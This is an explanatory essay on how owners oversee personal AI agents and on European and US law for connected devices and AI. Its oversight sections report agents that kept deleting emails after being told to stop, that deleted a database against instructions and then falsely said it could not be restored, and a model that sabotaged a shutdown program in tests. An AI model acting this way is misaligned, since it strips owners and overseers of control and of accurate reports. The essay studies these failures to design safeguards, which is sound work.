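| Approval prompt | Shows the owner a request and waits for a yes or no | The owner may say yes without reading it |
| Access limit | Restricts the agent to certain accounts, folders or websites | The agent can still do harm inside them |
| Spending limit | Caps each purchase or the monthly total | Allows bad purchases below the cap |
| Log | Records each request and its result | Helps only if someone reads it |
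| Undo | Restores an earlier version of a file or calendar | Can't recall an email someone has read |
| Stop control | Ends the agent's run | Leaves finished steps in place |

When an owner refuses a request, the software passes the refusal to the model, which may then try another way to reach the same goal. Refusing one action therefore works best alongside an access limit that blocks the alternatives.

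An instruction is also different from a control. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails she could delete and told it not to act until she approved. Her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and Yue believes it lost her instruction in the process. It started deleting emails and carried on when she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop. She had to run to the computer it was working on, where she could switch it off. An approval prompt in the surrounding software would not have depended on her instruction staying in the model's context.

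Undo can also be more or less reliable than it looks. In July 2025 an agent made by the programming tools company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, despite instructions not to change anything. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Owners should be able to find out what they can reverse without asking the agent that made the mistake.

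Access limits, unlike prompts, don't need anyone's attention, which is a large advantage. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code, its programming agent, to approved folders and network connections had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This approach is close to Tennenhouse's suggestion to guarantee broad, safe limits and leave the details to the software.

### How people use approval prompts

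Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since people should approve most of what a competent agent proposes. To measure how well people check requests, researchers would have to insert harmful ones and count how many people caught them. The experiment with agents in group chats came close to doing this, and many of the people who approved every message missed leaks of their own private information.

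Programmers' own accounts are less reassuring. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers that the software company Sonar published in January 2026, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. People tend to exaggerate their own diligence, so the share who always check may be even lower.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined when people step in. New users of Claude Code used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is everything the agent does between consecutive user messages.

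These two trends are consistent if experienced people stop approving each step and instead watch for signs of trouble, which is roughly what Tennenhouse meant by moving above the loop. Claude Code also helped people supervise it by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

These findings do not apply directly to an agent that handles a family's messages and money. Programmers can test code before using it, normally keep earlier versions, and are better than most people at recognising when an agent is going wrong. The people with 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, since those who disliked the tool would have given up earlier. Counting interruptions also misses the problems that nobody noticed.

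To reduce the number of approval prompts, Anthropic had a second model judge each action and block the risky ones. On ordinary traffic, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of actions, but it let through 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. This is much safer than approving every action automatically, though a careful person would still be better at judging actions with serious consequences.

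### Two hundred actions a day

An example with illustrative figures shows why it matters which actions a person has to approve. Suppose a personal agent takes 200 actions a day, 10 of which its owner could not reverse, such as sending a message or paying a bill, and that 2% of both the reversible and irreversible actions are mistakes. The agent would then attempt about four mistaken actions a day, nearly all reversible, with an irreversible one about every five days.

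An owner who approves 200 actions a day at 30 seconds each needs 100 minutes. Approval would take 33 minutes at 10 seconds each, and 3 hours and 20 minutes at a minute each. The owner could instead approve only the 10 irreversible actions and spend a minute on each. The table assumes that someone facing 200 prompts gets tired and catches half the mistakes, that someone facing 10 catches 90%, and that reversing a mistake takes five minutes.

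| | Approve all 200 | Approve only the 10 irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent approving | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Reversible mistakes that happen | 1.9 a day | 3.8 a day |
| Time spent reversing them | About 10 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Irreversible mistakes that happen | One every 10 days | One every 50 days |
| Total time | About 110 minutes | 29 minutes |

Selective approval saves about 80 minutes a day in this example and also prevents more of the serious mistakes. The second benefit depends entirely on the assumption that the owner gets tired. If the owner stayed equally alert through all 200 prompts, both methods would let through one irreversible mistake every 50 days, and requiring approval for everything would catch far more of the reversible ones, though it would still take over an hour longer.

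The calculation also assumes that the software correctly identifies which actions are irreversible. If it wrongly labeled one of the 10 as reversible, nobody would review that action, and irreversible mistakes would happen about once every 26 days, almost twice as often, even though the owner was just as careful. It would be sensible for the software to prompt the owner whenever it is unsure, since a few extra prompts take only minutes.

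Some harm could occur even if every action were labeled correctly. An agent might change a friend's email address in the contact list, which is easy to reverse, and later ask permission to send that friend a private letter. The owner sees the right name and approves, but the letter goes to a stranger. Reading a confidential file changes nothing and may need no approval, but if the agent then tells other contacts what the file says, that can't be undone. Small purchases can also add up, even if none looks serious by itself. Limits on spending and access protect against these problems better than more approval prompts.

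The share of irreversible actions varies a lot between uses. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it examined on its service for developers were irreversible, or fewer than two in 200. A personal assistant used mainly to write to people and buy things would surely have a higher share. In the example, 40 irreversible actions would take 40 minutes to approve, and the owner might start to click through them as quickly as before.

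### Who can stop it

A stop control should work even if the model tries to keep working on its task. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7. Those models are now old, and the test deliberately put the shutdown program where they could change it. The simplest lesson is to keep the stop control where the agent can't reach it.

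*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a September draft in which Microsoft puts human control ahead of a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and it must let a task fail if it can't finish it within the rules. This would cover an agent that responds to a refusal by finding a way round it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so it is too early to say whether models will follow it.

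Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued for outside controls a month later. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he compared an advanced model to a powerful employee who might make a mistake or come under someone else's influence, and said an authorised person must always be able to stop a model mid-task. The comparison is useful because companies limit employees' access to accounts and cancel the passwords of people who leave, rather than relying on good character alone.

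Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can also cause problems. If it has cancelled one flight but not yet booked another, its owner is left without a flight. A good stop control would therefore block new actions immediately, then list what the agent has finished, what it has left half done and what its owner can still reverse. It would also have to stop any other agents the first one had started and cancel any tasks it had scheduled. If the agent has access to money or messages, its owner also needs a way to withdraw that access from a phone. With that option, Yue would not have had to run across the house.

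Nadella's phrase doesn't specify who counts as authorised. In a company, it can be an administrator. In Colorado, the utility had the authority to change the thermostats, not the people in the hot rooms. Brey pointed out that many smart objects have several users, and that the owner may not be one of them. An employer may own the system in an office, and a family may disagree about the temperature of the living room. ISTAG wanted ordinary people to have control, which should include the person who is cold, even if the account is in someone else's name. A guest can turn a dial on the wall, but may have to telephone the account holder to stop an agent that controls the heating through that person's account.

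## Legal safeguards proposed in 2006 and the law since

A guest who has to telephone the account holder to stop an agent depends on that person's goodwill. SWAMI, the European project that wrote the dark scenarios, wanted people to have stronger protection. *Threats, Vulnerabilities and Safeguards in Ambient Intelligence* (Ahonen, Alahuhta and colleagues, 2006) set out the project's proposals, and an updated version became the book chapter *Safeguards* (2010). The researchers thought neither technology nor law could protect people on its own, because companies saw no profit in privacy tools, consumers found the tools hard to install, and hidden sensors would make data rules difficult to enforce.

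### What SWAMI proposed

SWAMI wanted devices to collect as little as possible. A device would store a few selected features of what it sensed, not the raw sound or video. Cameras and body sensors would serve only for safety until software could recognise sensitive moments and avoid recording them. People would be able to override any automatic action and return a system to an earlier state. For example, if software detected that someone bought beer every week and added it to every shopping list, that person could make it delete the pattern immediately. SWAMI also wanted people to be able to disconnect without appearing to have something to hide.

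The social proposals included technical standards, public purchasing of secure products, and privacy warnings like those on cigarette packets. The researchers acknowledged that some proposals were weak. Few people recognised privacy seals, although websites had carried them for about eight years, and a contract between each user and each service would probably be "take it or leave it". The researchers thought bad publicity might be one of the best safeguards, and the uproar over voice recordings in 2019 lends that view some support.

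SWAMI distinguished between legal rules that allow an intrusion under conditions and rules that forbid it. It preferred conditions for most purposes but proposed some prohibitions, such as a ban on surveillance in workplace bathrooms. It also proposed that the law protect a person's private data on a remote server much as it protects a home, for instance by requiring a search warrant. Outright bans have been rare, but in February 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a hidden microphone, under a law against disguised listening devices, and urged parents to destroy it.

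### Five laws and two omnibuses

Wright and colleagues concluded that legislators would have to amend existing law to fill its gaps. The European Union has since passed five laws that address many of the same issues.

| Law | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data, including profiles | Since 25 May 2018 |
| Data Act | Access to data from connected products | Since 12 September 2025, with a design duty for products sold after 12 September 2026 |
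| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of connected products | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Harm from defective products, including software | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act: disclosure | Telling people they are dealing with a machine | Since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: human oversight | High-risk systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

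The dates in the last row are new. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" to simplify its digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. The part on AI became law in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to the dates listed in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those rules had been due on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the technical standards that companies need and the national bodies meant to check compliance were both late. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the duty to tell people about a machine kept its original date.

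The other part of the package would change the GDPR and the Data Act, but it is not yet law. National governments agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

### Consent to sensors nobody notices

European data law in 2006 relied heavily on informing people and asking for their consent. Like Langheinrich, SWAMI doubted that this would work with many hidden sensors, or when people had no real choice. The researchers proposed notices that software could read, so that a personal agent could sort through them and respond on its owner's behalf. They also pointed out that the law would then have to decide how much weight to give an agent's consent.

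The GDPR tightened the rules on consent, which must be specific, freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Companies can often avoid asking for consent by relying on another legal ground, such as a contract or their own legitimate interests. The GDPR has no rule on consent by an agent. The Commission's omnibus would require websites to respect privacy choices that a browser sends automatically, which is close to what SWAMI suggested about 20 years earlier.

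A more useful answer is to rely less on consent. Under the GDPR's rule on data protection by design and by default, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must build protection into its systems. Its default settings must limit how much data it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. These duties apply whether or not anyone reads a privacy notice. In September 2023 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly because it had made children's accounts public by default.

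But the rule applies to whoever uses the data, so a company that makes a microphone and never receives the recordings has no such duty. The Cyber Resilience Act will partly close this gap by requiring manufacturers to limit the data their products process to what they need to serve their purpose.

### Profiles of people without names

SWAMI's second concern was software that profiles people without identifying them. A shop might recognise the same tagged coat each week and adjust its offers without learning the customer's name. Lawyers disagreed about whether such profiles counted as personal data. SWAMI's researchers thought existing law could cover them, but no court had ruled on the question. They wanted legislators to extend the law to all profiling if necessary.

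The GDPR settled part of the argument by defining profiling and by recognizing online identifiers and singling out as ways to identify a person. In 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly gets the same protection as an explicit statement. The GDPR still does not cover truly anonymous group profiles. The Commission's omnibus would have narrowed the definition of personal data, but White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that national governments want to keep the existing one.

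SWAMI also recommended that people be able to learn what companies had inferred about them, and warned that companies might call this information a trade secret. An Austrian mobile phone operator later refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This is a good rule, but few people will go to court over such a small contract.

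The GDPR took over its limit on automated decisions from the 1995 directive. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. In December 2023 the Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid by holding that a credit score is itself a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The rule clearly covers a refused loan, but not most of the daily choices a household agent makes. A company can also avoid the rule by having a person review each decision, even though people often miss mistakes when they approve an agent's work.

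### Security and access to device data

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers will have to ensure that their products have no known exploitable flaws and have secure default settings when sold. They will also have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is normally used for less time. Owners will have to be able to reset a product to its original state, which is a less precise version of the remedy SWAMI proposed for the unwanted beer. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to report a flaw after learning that attackers are exploiting it.

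The act would have stopped the factory passwords that let Mirai take over cameras. It will do less about prompt injection, since nobody knows how to remove that weakness completely. Most of the act doesn't apply until December 2027, so it is too early to judge. Narrower security rules for wireless devices have applied since August 2025.

The Data Act lets people obtain the data that their connected products generate and pass it to another company, such as an independent repairer. The owner of a smart heating system could change service providers without losing years of readings. The Act generally excludes what the manufacturer has inferred from the data, which was SWAMI's main priority for disclosure. Its rights belong to people who own or rent the product, so guests are not covered.

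### Liability when several devices fail together

SWAMI argued that the liability rules of its time would fail the people who most needed them. Someone hurt by a connected system would have to find out which of many companies was responsible, then prove fault and trace the cause through software that nobody outside the company could inspect. Makers of defective products were already liable without fault under a 1985 directive, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. SWAMI proposed that victims should be able to claim full compensation from the company they had dealt with directly, which could then recover shares from the others. It was more tentative about making software companies liable without fault, and suggested requiring them to disprove their responsibility instead.

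The revised Product Liability Directive goes further. Software now counts as a product, and its maker is liable for a defect without proof of fault. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A hacker's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the victim. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a likely defect when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one.

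After SWAMI's bus crash in Florence, these rules would help a passenger whose health monitor had sent false data. Mrs Klein's family would have a harder case because, although a lack of security or safety updates can make a product defective, her monitor's maker could reply that an update existed and her insurer had refused to pay for it. The directive also doesn't cover the paramedics' judgement, because it applies to products, not medical services.

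The directive has two limits that matter for AI agents. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost personal files, but not for breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, such as the cost of a wrong flight booked by an agent. A maker can also usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. This defence is generous to AI makers, because their systems often behave in ways they did not expect.

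The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove in other cases, but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on national law. The GDPR already gives people a right to compensation for privacy violations, and a company that breaks the rules must prove it was not responsible for the harm to avoid paying.

### The AI Act's overseers

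The AI Act's human oversight rule is European law's closest equivalent to SWAMI's override. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The maker must design the system to allow this, and the organisation using it must choose competent people for the task.

High-risk systems include those that select job applicants or decide who gets credit. A household agent is probably not high-risk. The 2026 amendments make this clearer by specifying that systems meant only for user assistance, automation or convenience do not have a "safety function". An agent sold as a convenience could therefore control a family's boiler with no legal requirement for a stop button. This seems a mistake, at least for heating and locks, where a bad decision can hurt someone.

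The disclosure rule does apply in the home. Makers must design AI systems that deal directly with people to let them know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Dimitrios's D-Me, which answered his wife in his own voice, would break this rule if a company sold it in Europe today. A notice at the start of the call would be enough to comply.

SWAMI reported finding no legal remedy for advertising that manipulates people. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that deliberately manipulate or deceive people into choices that cause significant harm. The ban would probably not cover George's mirror, because an unnecessary $900 holiday is unlikely to count as significant harm.

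### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The FTC mostly acts after something has gone wrong, by accusing a company of unfair or deceptive conduct. In 2013 it brought its first case about a connected household device, against TRENDnet, which had sold cameras as secure. Hackers had posted live video from nearly 700 of them online. The company had to set up a security programme and accept outside audits for 20 years. The cases over Alexa recordings and General Motors' driving data followed much the same pattern.

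With this approach, regulators avoid writing rules for products that fail, and their investigations can uncover facts that a company would never volunteer. But by the time regulators act, the victims have already lost their privacy, and an order usually binds only the company that signed it. Europe also depends on late enforcement more than its laws suggest. TikTok's fine, for example, concerned settings from 2020.

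Some states have gone further. An Illinois law from 2008 lets people claim $1,000 or $5,000 when a company collects their fingerprints or face scans without permission, and they don't have to prove a financial loss. SWAMI had recommended such fixed damages because small harms rarely justify a lawsuit. A Washington state law that took effect for most companies in March 2024 protects health information that software has inferred from other data. As written, it would give unusually good protection to a guest in Seattle whose illness an agent guessed.

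### A guest with a bad back

Suppose a dinner guest called Lena mentions that her back hurts. An agent on the kitchen speaker picks this up, finds her name in the host's calendar and infers that she needs a painkiller. It orders ibuprofen from an online pharmacy with the host's money. Lena takes two tablets. She is already on a blood thinner, which the agent had no information about, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

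The company that runs the agent has the most duties. If it processes the conversation on its servers, the GDPR applies to what it does with Lena's data. Her back pain is health information, so the company needs a special justification to use it, normally her explicit consent, which she didn't give. It should also have designed the agent to ignore remarks like hers by default. Lena can ask for a copy of her data, but the company may reply that it can't tell which voice is hers. She would then have to reveal more about herself to help it identify her.

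The host has very few duties because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, which clearly include a private dinner. The exemption would not cover someone who ran a guesthouse. Some countries also make it a crime to record a private conversation secretly, but a host who forgot about the speaker probably did not intend to record anyone.

The pharmacy must follow the rules on selling medicines, which differ between countries, and protect the order as health data. In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the details of an online order for pharmacy-only medicine are health data, even when no prescription is needed and the customer might be buying for someone else. If the agent telephones the pharmacist, its maker must have designed it to disclose that it is a machine. If it fills in the website's form, no EU law clearly requires it to identify itself.

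It's also unclear whether the host has to pay. In 2006, SWAMI called for laws to recognise contracts made by software agents. The United Nations' trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracts in 2024, but it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Most courts would probably hold the host to the order, since the host set up the agent. EU buyers have 14 days to cancel most online purchases, but the exceptions include opened goods that can't be returned for health reasons.

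The hardest question is who pays for Lena's injury. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The agent's maker could argue that its software also only gave bad advice. Lena could answer that the agent went beyond advice by buying the tablets, and that the new directive expressly covers software. She has the better argument, but no court has yet decided such a case.

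Lena's position is much weaker if her friend, the host, runs a free, open-source agent with a language model on a home computer. No company receives her data and the host is exempt from the GDPR, so nobody has a duty to her under it. The Product Liability Directive also excludes free software supplied outside a business. Local processing is usually better for privacy, but here it leaves Lena with little except an ordinary negligence claim against her friend.

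### Did Europe regulate too early?

The best argument against early regulation is that legislators can't know which uses will spread, so they impose costs on products that would have been harmless or would have failed anyway. The 2009 recommendation on RFID tags addressed dangers that clothing tags have hardly caused. Regulation may also keep good products from being made. Economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave. The number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, but some of the apps that were never released might have become popular.

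Legislators had to postpone the AI Act's main duties because the standards were not ready, after companies had already spent money preparing for the original deadline of August 2026. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still drafts in July 2026, almost two years after the act entered into force.

SWAMI's researchers had heard a similar objection to strict liability, which critics said would discourage experimental and life-saving software. They weighed this against the argument that liability would make companies test their software more carefully. Elsewhere in the chapter, they urged industry to pay for better safeguards and quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argued that companies would not fix bad software until it was in their financial interest. They added that liability rules might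 harm competition less than some feared if they applied equally to all companies. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon makes a broader version of this case, arguing that people and businesses invest more readily in markets with clear and dependable rules.

The objection is strongest against rules that try to predict particular uses, such as the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, and much weaker against liability, which costs a careful company little if its product never spreads or never hurts anyone. Basic security requirements also have to come early, because a camera with a bad password may stay on a wall for ten years, and a law passed after the first attack is hard to apply to cameras already installed.
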